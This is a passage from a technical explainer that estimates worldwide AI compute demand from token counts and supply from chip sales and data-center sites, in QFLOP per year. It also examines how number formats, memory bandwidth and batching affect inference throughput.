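- × 365 days = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOPs a year, or 0.0012 QFLOP

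The first line roughly describes ChatGPT. OpenAI says its models reach more than a billion active users, and Parekh cites the company's summer 2025 figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day. The 6,800 tokens are the OpenRouter average, which may be too high for casual chat. The 100 billion active parameters are an assumption.

Agents change the third factor most. An agent works on a task by calling a model repeatedly, and each call includes the instructions, the model's earlier output and any tool results. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool then returns another 500. Over 50 calls, the model receives 1,725,000 input tokens and writes 25,000, for a total of 1,750,000, or 257 times as many as the average request above. Doubling the calls to 100 would multiply the total by 3.4, because the input grows with every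 call.

Most of that input is repeated. With perfect caching, the model would process only about 60,000 new tokens over the 50 calls, nine times as many as in the average request. If 1% of the chatbot's 2.5 billion daily requests became agent tasks like this one, they would add 4.4 × 10^13 tokens a day without caching, more than twice the total for all the other requests. With perfect caching, they would add about 9% of that total. Forecasts that include agents therefore need an explicit assumption about caching.

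Agents already account for most AI use inside some AI companies. At OpenAI, agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens staff use each week. Daily token use by Google's internal developer tools rose from half a trillion in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, according to Pichai.

### Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month

If a company publishes its token total, we can skip the first three factors. Pichai announced in May 2026 that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. At this rate, Google takes less than four hours to process as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

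Twelve such months come to 3.84 × 10^16 tokens. With 100 billion active parameters, the yearly total is

(3.84 × 10^16) × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 7.7 × 10^27 FLOPs,

or about 0.008 QFLOP. The result is proportional to the assumed size of the model.

| Average active parameters | FLOPs per year | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 7.7 × 10^26 | 0.0008 |
| 100 billion | 7.7 × 10^27 | 0.008 |
| 1 trillion | 7.7 × 10^28 | 0.08 |

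The figure of 3.84 × 10^16 tokens is a yearly rate based on one month, not the total for 2026. Google's volume grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, somewhat less than the roughly tenfold growth that Epoch AI mentions. If the growth was steady, Google processed about 45% of 3.84 × 10^16 tokens in those twelve months. At the same growth rate, it would process about three times 3.84 × 10^16 tokens in the following twelve months.

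Google doesn't disclose how many active parameters its main models have, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest. Its API traffic, meaning requests from other companies' software, was about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in Search, which need to be cheap and fast. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that since 9 October, Google has limited free users of the Gemini app to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they previously had. Both points suggest that small models handle many of the tokens.

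The average model size, weighted by tokens, could be high even if small models process most of the tokens. If a 10-billion-parameter model processed 90% of the tokens and a trillion-parameter model processed 10%, the average would be 109 billion parameters, and the large model would do 92% of the operations. The share of tokens that go to the largest models matters more than the size of the typical model, and that share can't be worked out from the total.

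Pichai's token count doesn't separate input from output, and he didn't specify whether it includes cached input. If it does, and if there are eight input tokens for each output token and 80% of the input is cached, only 29% of the tokens would need a forward pass. The middle row would then fall from 0.008 to 0.002 QFLOP.

### Token totals from other providers

Other published totals cover different kinds of traffic. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that its APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute, excluding ChatGPT. Google's closest equivalent, which Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes as "direct API use by our customers", had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, according to Rijo.

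TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) quotes the head of ByteDance's cloud business on token use by the company's Doubao models, and CGTN (2026) cites China's National Data Bureau on token use nationwide. The only worldwide figure here is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that Epoch AI cites.

| Traffic | Date | Trillion tokens per day | QFLOP per year at 100 billion active parameters |
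|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 105 | 0.008 |
| Google, APIs | October 2026 | 46 | 0.003 |
| OpenAI, APIs | March 2026 | 22 | 0.002 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | June 2026 | 180 | 0.013 |
| China, all providers | March 2026 | 140 | 0.010 |
| World, estimate | by May 2026 | 440 | 0.032 |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. The Chinese figures are hard to compare with the others. In March, Doubao alone processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, which leaves under 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else in China. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* names AI-generated video as the main driver of the national total. In TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026), the head of ByteDance's cloud business credits both video and agents for Doubao's recent growth. We don't know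 how ByteDance counts a video in tokens, so we can't convert its total into operations with any confidence, and 0.013 QFLOP could be much too high or much too low.

Some companies publish only partial data. Microsoft had over 300 customers on track to process more than a trillion tokens each in 2026 on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. That implies a total of at least 300 trillion tokens a year, or about 0.8 trillion a day, but the true total could be many times higher. In July, Microsoft (2026) added that the number of customers using tokens at that rate had quadrupled in a year.

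### Tokens served and tokens wanted

All of these totals measure consumption, which may be lower than demand for tokens because providers limit how much each customer can use or don't have enough chips. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai describes Google as still "supply constrained" but doesn't say by how much. Microsoft's chief financial officer also said in October 2025 that demand exceeded supply, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times.

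If we measure demand by consumption, the ratio of demand to supply can never exceed one, because nobody can consume operations that the chips didn't perform. The ratio then shows how busy the chips are, but it can't reveal a shortage.

The amount people want also depends on the price. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, making it worth using for tasks that didn't justify the old price. A high price can push customers to smaller models. Pichai said in May that many companies were already using up their token budgets for the year, and suggested they move most of their work to Google's cheaper Flash model. A company that switched to a smaller model could use the same number of tokens and far fewer operations, so its unmet demand for the larger model wouldn't show up in the token total.

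To get around these limits, Epoch AI looked at software engineers whose employers pay for heavy use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Together they would want about 14 trillion output tokens a day at Meta's average, or 350 trillion at Apple's limit.

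Under the coding assumptions above, each output token comes with five uncached input tokens. Serving this demand with Kimi K2.6 would take 0.002 to 0.05 QFLOP per year, excluding attention. The upper end is weak evidence because it assumes every engineer would spend the most that some Apple engineers may spend. The lower end is based on actual use, but at a company that can afford more tokens than most.

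## Estimating how many operations AI data centers can supply

Token totals don't show how much more the chips could do. To find that out, we have to start from the chips:

operations per year ≈ working chips × peak rate × share of time running × utilization × 3.16 × 10^7.

The share of time running is the fraction of the year a chip spends running jobs. Chips sit idle during repairs and maintenance, and when nobody has work for them. Utilization applies only to the hours when a chip is running a job.

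Epoch AI provides an indirect clue to the share of time running. Large AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. Power is only a rough guide, since an idle chip still draws some and a busy chip may draw less than its maximum. The estimates below assume that chips run 80% of the time at 40% utilization, so they perform 32% of the operations they could at full speed. A million H100s then supply

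10^6 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.8 × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 10^28 FLOPs a year, or 0.01 QFLOP.

That is a fifth less than if the chips ran all the time. Both percentages are guesses when applied to the whole world. A million chips would supply 0.004 QFLOP if they ran 60% of the time at 20% utilization, and 0.014 QFLOP if they ran 90% of the time at 50% utilization.

The 39% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B comes from all the chip-hours in its 72-day run, so it already includes any hours lost to failures. To avoid subtracting that downtime twice, an estimate that uses such a figure should lower the share of time running only for the time between jobs.

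### Counting chips from sales

One way to count the world's AI chips is to add up chipmakers' sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Chipmakers rarely publish consistent unit numbers, so it also uses revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, if a company earned $30 billion from chips at an average price of $30,000, it sold about a million chips. If the average price was actually $25,000, it sold 1.2 million.

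Most of the resulting 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

The researchers then convert the chips to H100 equivalents, because the number of chips can be a poor measure of their capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of those shipments doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer TPUs are faster.

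A sold chip may sit in a warehouse or an unfinished building for months. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million of them were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter of delay reduces the number running by a fifth. For OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI allows for delays of half a quarter to two quarters. If the same range held worldwide, between 13 and 18 million H100 equivalents would have been running.

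Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this raises the total only slightly while the stock grows so fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up only 1 ÷ 2.5³, or about 6%, of everything ever sold. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year for long enough, they would make up about 30%, and the age at which owners scrap their chips would matter a lot. The count also leaves out smaller chipmakers, which lowers the total slightly.

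### Counting chips from individual sites

The other way is to find the data centers and estimate what is inside each one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to do this with satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. AI data centers look different from warehouses because they have rows of cooling units, backup generators, and a substation.

The cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. From that they calculate the maximum IT load, which is the most power the computing equipment can draw, without cooling and other overhead:

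maximum IT load ≈ cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

chips ≈ maximum IT load ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

A satellite image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

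The estimates are rarely that close. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

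Even an accurate estimate of a data center's power isn't enough to identify its chips. If nobody has disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever it had bought about a quarter earlier. Disclosed chip counts can be ambiguous because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs. "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs, though in Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000.

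The capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, can be estimated from both its chips and its cooling equipment. SpaceX's securities filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s. At 2.53 H100 equivalents each, 440,000 chips equal about 1.11 million H100s, the total that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for the site in August. The same chips imply a maximum IT load of 946 MW, while the cooling equipment suggests about 850 MW.

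Site counts miss much more of the world's AI compute than sales counts do. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its data-center database covers 46% of the world's installed total, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing data centers are probably smaller than 100 MW. Site counts have the advantage of including only chips that have a building, power and cooling, and they show where those chips are.

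### The largest sites

These were the five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's data in late November 2026. The last column uses 0.01 QFLOP per million H100 equivalents.

| Site | Owner | Main users | Maximum IT load (MW) | H100 equivalents | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.015 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.010 |
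| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.008 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.008 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.008 |

Rankings like this go out of date within weeks. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first by power and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

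Projections for individual sites are even less reliable. In June, Epoch AI projected that four sites would reach roughly a million H100 equivalents by mid-November. Colossus 2 and Abilene did, but Prometheus, which was supposed to get there by October, was at 770,000 in late November, and the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, wasn't in the top five. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates rather than construction delays, but anyone forecasting supply by adding up planned sites should expect many to be late.

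China's sites are much smaller. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100 equivalents, which is 7.3% of Colossus 2's 1,112,000. The share falls to 5.5% with the late-November figure for Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of the maximum IT load that Colossus 2 had in August, so much of the gap in computing capacity comes from Huawei's less efficient chips.

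The Horinger estimate depends heavily on when each building started operating. The researchers concluded that one was operating by 18 August because colored streaks in a satellite image showed that its cooling fans were spinning. Including that building nearly doubled the estimate, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents. If it had still been empty, Horinger would have had under 4% of Colossus 2's capacity. The number of chips in a full building is also uncertain, and Epoch AI multiplies that number by the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

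Horinger may not be China's largest AI site, since Epoch AI's June data credited Alibaba's Zhangbei site with about 130,000 H100 equivalents. The 7% also doesn't measure the two countries' total capacity. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which puts China at about 14% of the American total.

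### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from these same companies. A world total should therefore count chips either by owner or by user. Adding Amazon's chips to Anthropic's, for example, would count the New Carlisle site twice, because Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic uses them.

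To estimate OpenAI's computing capacity, Epoch AI starts with the company's own figure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It divides that power among Nvidia's chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales as OpenAI's fleet grew. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant the power of its computing equipment or of whole facilities, including cooling. If it meant whole facilities, the estimate would fall to just over a million. But a separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher estimate.

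The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate of over a million H100 equivalents starts from a 1.4 GW figure in a memo that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote for investors. Raising the share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% only lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents of Trainium chips alone, which is consistent with the estimate. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while according to the memo, it had about three quarters as much power. This may be because much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, and its chips may also have been cheaper.

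There is also no agreed way to count the chips that Microsoft, Amazon or Google use to sell OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks the choice of method could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use many of theirs for older kinds of AI, such as choosing which ads to show, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's total. Comparing the world total with demand for chatbots and agents would overstate supply unless the demand figure also included the other work these chips do.

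### The world stock in QFLOP per year

A million H100 equivalents can supply 0.01 QFLOP per year, so the 16 million running at the end of 2025 could supply 0.16 QFLOP per year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total sales keep that pace through 2026, they will reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, about 40 million of those will be running by then, enough to supply 0.4 QFLOP per year.

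The site data give a similar number. Epoch AI's 99 sites have a combined maximum IT load of 15.7 GW. If they averaged as many H100 equivalents per gigawatt as the five sites in the table, they would hold about 17 million. Dividing by the 46% coverage gives 37 million worldwide, or 22 to 57 million across the 90% interval for coverage.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates the coverage by comparing its sites with its own sales data. Dividing by the coverage therefore mostly recovers the sales estimate, and an error in the sales data would affect both results. The interval is still a useful guide to the uncertainty. It corresponds to roughly 0.2 to 0.6 QFLOP per year, excluding uncertainty about running time or utilization.

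The total for 2026 is lower than the year-end rate. Steady growth from 16 million to 40 million gives an average of 26 million, or 0.26 QFLOP for the year.

### How number formats change the answer

All of these totals use the BF16 peak rate. In FP8, 40 million H100 equivalents would supply 0.8 QFLOP per year if utilization stayed at 40%. At the 17% that DeepSeek reached, they would supply 0.34 QFLOP, slightly less than the BF16 figure.

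FP4 causes a different problem, because the H100 doesn't support it. A GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents in BF16 or FP8. In FP4 it can do about five times as many operations per second as an H100 can in FP8, and the newer GB300 can do 7.6 times as many. Forty million H100 equivalents could therefore supply very different amounts of FP4 computation depending on how many of the chips are new.

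Estimates also need to specify which 8-bit format they use. NVIDIA rates a GB300 rack at 720 quadrillion operations per second in FP8, a floating-point format, but only 24 quadrillion in INT8, a format for whole numbers. An analyst who used the INT8 figure by mistake would underestimate the rack's FP8 capacity by a factor of 30.

Company announcements often omit the number format. Oracle (2025) advertised a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s for its 800,000-GPU Zettascale10 cluster, or 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, without stating the format. NVIDIA gives two FP4 ratings for a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs, 1,440 and 720 petaFLOP/s, or 20 and 10 per GPU. In its table for a similar GB300 system, NVIDIA labels the larger FP4 number "sparse" and the smaller one "dense". Oracle's number matches the sparse FP4 rating. heise online's *Zettascale10* reports that Oracle calculated its total by adding up 20 petaFLOP/s of FP4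 for each chip.

A chip's sparse rating is calculated for matrices in which two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, and it includes the multiplications the chip skips. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so the dense rating is a better basis for estimating supply.

Here is what the 800,000 GPUs could do at full speed all year, using the GB200's ratings:

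| Rating | PetaFLOP/s per GPU | ZettaFLOP/s in total | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 16 | 0.50 |
| FP4, dense | 10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 2 | 0.06 |

Oracle's figure is eight times the dense BF16 rating. If the cluster uses GB300s, the dense FP4 rate rises to 15 petaFLOP/s per GPU, but the other rows stay the same. If the cluster runs 80% of the time at 40% utilization, the BF16 total falls to 0.02 QFLOP per year, or 4% of the total calculated from the advertised rate.

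Published specifications don't always reliably show whether a rating assumes sparsity. In the GB300 system table, NVIDIA labels the FP8 rating of 720 petaFLOP/s as "without sparsity", but that is 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU, twice the dense rate that Epoch AI uses. Comparing formats is a quick check, since a chip with 2.5 petaFLOP/s in dense BF16 should have about 5 petaFLOP/s in dense FP8.

### World estimates on one basis

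Published estimates of world capacity are closer together than they look. The table converts them to H100 equivalents and then to operations, again assuming 80% running time and 40% utilization.

| Estimate | As published | Number format | H100 equivalents | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in *GATE*, 2023 | At most 10^22 FLOP/s | Not stated | 10 million, if BF16 | 0.10 |
| AI 2027, March 2025 | 10 million H100 equivalents | 16-bit | 10 million | 0.10 |
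| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 16 million H100 equivalents running | 8-bit, dense | 16 million | 0.16 |
| AMD, January 2026 | Nearly 100 zettaFLOP/s | Not stated | 25 million, if sparse FP8 | 0.25 |
| AI 2027, projection for end of 2027 | 100 million H100 equivalents | 16-bit | 100 million | 1.0 |

The yearly total in *GATE*, 0.3 QFLOP, is three times the figure in the table because it assumes full speed all year. The 2023 rate in *GATE* also looks high for its date, but it doesn't really conflict with the count in AI 2027. AI 2027 counts 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, which would have a BF16 peak of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The estimate in *GATE* is an upper limit, and if it refers to FP8, it corresponds to 5 million H100s.

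AMD's figure of 100 zettaFLOP/s can't be a dense BF16 rate, because reaching it would take about 100 million H100s, five times as many H100 equivalents as chipmakers had sold by then. In sparse FP8 it would take 25 million, much closer to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million. AMD may have used another combination of formats, or just a round number, since it describes growth from "about 1 zettaflop" in 2022 as roughly a hundredfold. AMD also expects world capacity to exceed 10 yottaFLOP/s within five years. If that is a dense BF16 rate, it would supply over 300 QFLOP per year at full speed. If it is a sparse FP8 rate, it would supply about 25 QFLOP per year at realistic running time and utilization.

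AI 2027 is the clearest about how it measures chip performance. It multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the number format and compares the product with the H100's, which is about 989 teraFLOP/s × 16 bits, so the choice of format usually makes no difference.

Its April 2025 forecast has also held up well so far. It projected a cumulative stock of 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million by then. It projected 40 million for the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's growth rate implies cumulative sales of 50 million. At that rate, cumulative sales would reach 125 million by the end of 2027, with about 100 million running. Those running chips could supply 1 QFLOP per year, a quarter of what Azhar and colleagues forecast for 2028.

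## Where FLOP counts mislead about hardware, and why they are still used

The supply estimates above assume that chips perform useful operations at 40% of their peak rate. Training runs come close to that, but a chip generating text for one user may stay below 1% even if it runs constantly, because fetching each parameter from memory takes far longer than multiplying by it.

### Operations per byte

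An AI chip keeps a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. For the H100, NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. At its BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the chip can therefore do the following number of operations while it moves one byte:

(989 × 10^12) ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 295.

A job that does fewer than 295 operations with each byte leaves some of the arithmetic units waiting, and its speed depends on the memory:

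attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak rate) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth).

Engineers call this the roofline model because its graph slopes up like a roof and then levels off at the peak rate.

Decoding for a single user is at the bottom of the slope. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. That is one operation per byte, so utilization can't exceed 1 ÷ 295, or about 0.3%. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. For each token, the chip takes 18 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Software that checks whether the chip is running a job would still report it as fully busy.

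Shorter number formats speed up decoding but don't raise utilization. An 8-bit parameter takes one byte, so the chip does two operations per byte read from memory, the upper end of the range that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives for decode. But the H100's peak rate is also twice as high in FP8 as in 16-bit formats.

Prefill is much more efficient because the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to every token of the input. A 1,000-token prompt therefore allows about 1,000 operations per byte. Training works the same way, with even more tokens at once. Arithmetic is usually the limit in both cases, so a FLOP count is a good guide to how long the work will take.

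### Serving many users together

Providers raise utilization during decoding by serving many users in one batch. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for one token from every user, so 100 users give about 100 operations per byte read. An H100 needs about 295 users to reach its peak FLOP rate. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 240 for Google's TPU v5e.

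Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense models. Each expert receives tokens from only some of the users, but a large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips still have to read almost every parameter. The required batch grows by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 18 for DeepSeek-V3, bringing it to about 5,400 users. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) estimates only 2,400 for DeepSeek because it assumes that 32 of 256 experts are active. DeepSeek's engineers describe eight active experts per token, plus one that every token uses (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

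Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each extra user adds a separate stored context for the chip to read. In standard attention, the chip does about one operation per byte of cache it reads, however many users it serves.

How To Scale Your Model uses the example of LLaMA 2 13B, an older model, running on eight TPU v5e chips. With 8,192 tokens of context, each user's cache uses 6.7 GB, so four users' caches need as much memory as the whole model. The table compares this with a version whose cache is a fifth the size. The speeds are theoretical maximums, and the utilization figures include attention.

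| Users | Tokens per second, 6.7 GB cache | Utilization | Tokens per second, 1.3 GB cache | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 0.4% | 240 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 788 | 1.6% | 2,212 | 4.6% |
| 240 | 964 | 2.0% | 4,529 | 9.4% |

With the large cache, going from 16 to 240 users would raise output by only 22%, and these chips don't have enough memory for more than 16. With the small cache, they have room for at least 64.

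Large providers do much better than this. DeepSeek published data for 24 hours in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. On average, 1,814 H800 chips were serving its models. They processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. That leaves 434 billion tokens that needed a forward pass:

(434 × 10^9) × 2 × (37 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

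At the BF16 peak, the chips could have done 1.55 × 10^23 operations that day, so utilization was about 21%. Including attention operations would raise this figure. It covers both prefill and decoding, and utilization during decoding alone was probably lower. The combined figure is still about 60 times the limit for a single user and over half the utilization DeepSeek reached in training.

### Epoch AI's model of inference capacity

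In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to estimate how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. They assumed that all 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were serving Kimi K2.6. Kimi has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and takes up 500 GB in a 4-bit format. The GPUs work in racks of 72, and each rack has a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second.

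For each stage, the researchers calculated how long the arithmetic would take and how long it would take to move the data. These are their results for one GB200 rack serving B users at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, all 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

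Prefill reads the 500 GB of parameters once, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. Decode reads them again for every output token, along with each user's cache.

A technique called chunked prefill lets the rack process the next users' input while decoding keeps the memory busy. The whole batch then takes either 1.5 × B or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two are equal at 869 users. Below that, memory is the limit. Above it, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users no longer increases the rack's output. With 25,000 input tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the data movement. (The study also gives 0.3 × B for the arithmetic in decode, which fits its formula better than 0.5 × B. That would move the first crossover to about 1,100 users.)

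The researchers then added speculative decoding, which triples decoding speed at a fixed batch size but does not speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. In theory, the chips could then generate 36 billion tokens per second.

To see how far real systems fall short, the researchers used 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, from the research firm SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. They adjusted three numbers to fit the model's predictions to the measured delays. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the model doesn't represent separately.

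After this calibration, the estimate for all the chips was 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

Without calibration, the model overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average. It was closer for the runs with the highest throughput, which most resemble the systems in the estimate. But the largest Kimi runs in the benchmark used far less hardware than a full rack, so the estimate is still an extrapolation. The estimate also includes chips that buyers hadn't yet installed and leaves none for training. Epoch AI published the study in a series for its researchers' own, more informal views.

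### Why a simple FLOP estimate is 33 to 1,300 times higher

A simpler estimate divides the chips' total peak rate by two operations per active parameter. There were about 27,000 GB200 racks at 720 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 21,000 GB300 racks at 1,080, which gives

(4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 660 billion tokens per second.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Epoch AI's estimate, output tokens per second | Simple estimate is higher by | Factor due to ignoring input | Factor due to everything else |
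|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 110 | 26 | 4.2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 1,300 | 129 | 10 |

Most of the gap arises because the simple estimate treats all 660 billion tokens as output, although a request with 8,000 input tokens makes the chips process nine tokens for each one they write. For these requests, correcting the count leaves a factor of 3.7. A factor of about 2 separates the corrected count from the theoretical 36 billion, mostly because attention adds operations and runs in a slower 8-bit format. The other factor of 1.8 is the shortfall of real systems that the calibration found. For the longest requests, attention takes several times as many operations as the parameters do.

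Waiting for memory therefore explains little of the gap. Users in this scenario accept 35 tokens per second, which allows very large batches, and there is plenty of input to process while the memory is busy. A FLOP count that included input and attention would have been off by only about a factor of two for the short requests. The error would be larger for a service with small batches, or one that has already cached most of its input, because decode would make up more of the work.

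The study also implies that, for the short requests, the chips run at 27% of their FP4 peak, doing 1.15 × 10^22 operations per second on parameters. That same rate is 133% of their BF16 peak, because the FP4 peak is four to six times higher. A supply estimate based on 40% of the BF16 peak would be too low by a factor of three for this kind of inference, but would have been too high by a factor of two for DeepSeek's service in 2025.

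### Token demand is growing faster than capacity

The study found that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold per year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Since the slower of the two eventually limits output, the researchers expect the number of tokens the chips can produce from a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold per year. Google's total token use and Exponential View's estimate of worldwide use were both growing about tenfold per year.

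Epoch AI's bandwidth figure runs against a long trend. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit peak rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect this gap to keep widening. The two findings measure different things, since Epoch AI adds up all the chips shipped and Ma and Patterson compare successive designs. But Epoch AI's recent totals don't show bandwidth becoming scarcer relative to arithmetic.

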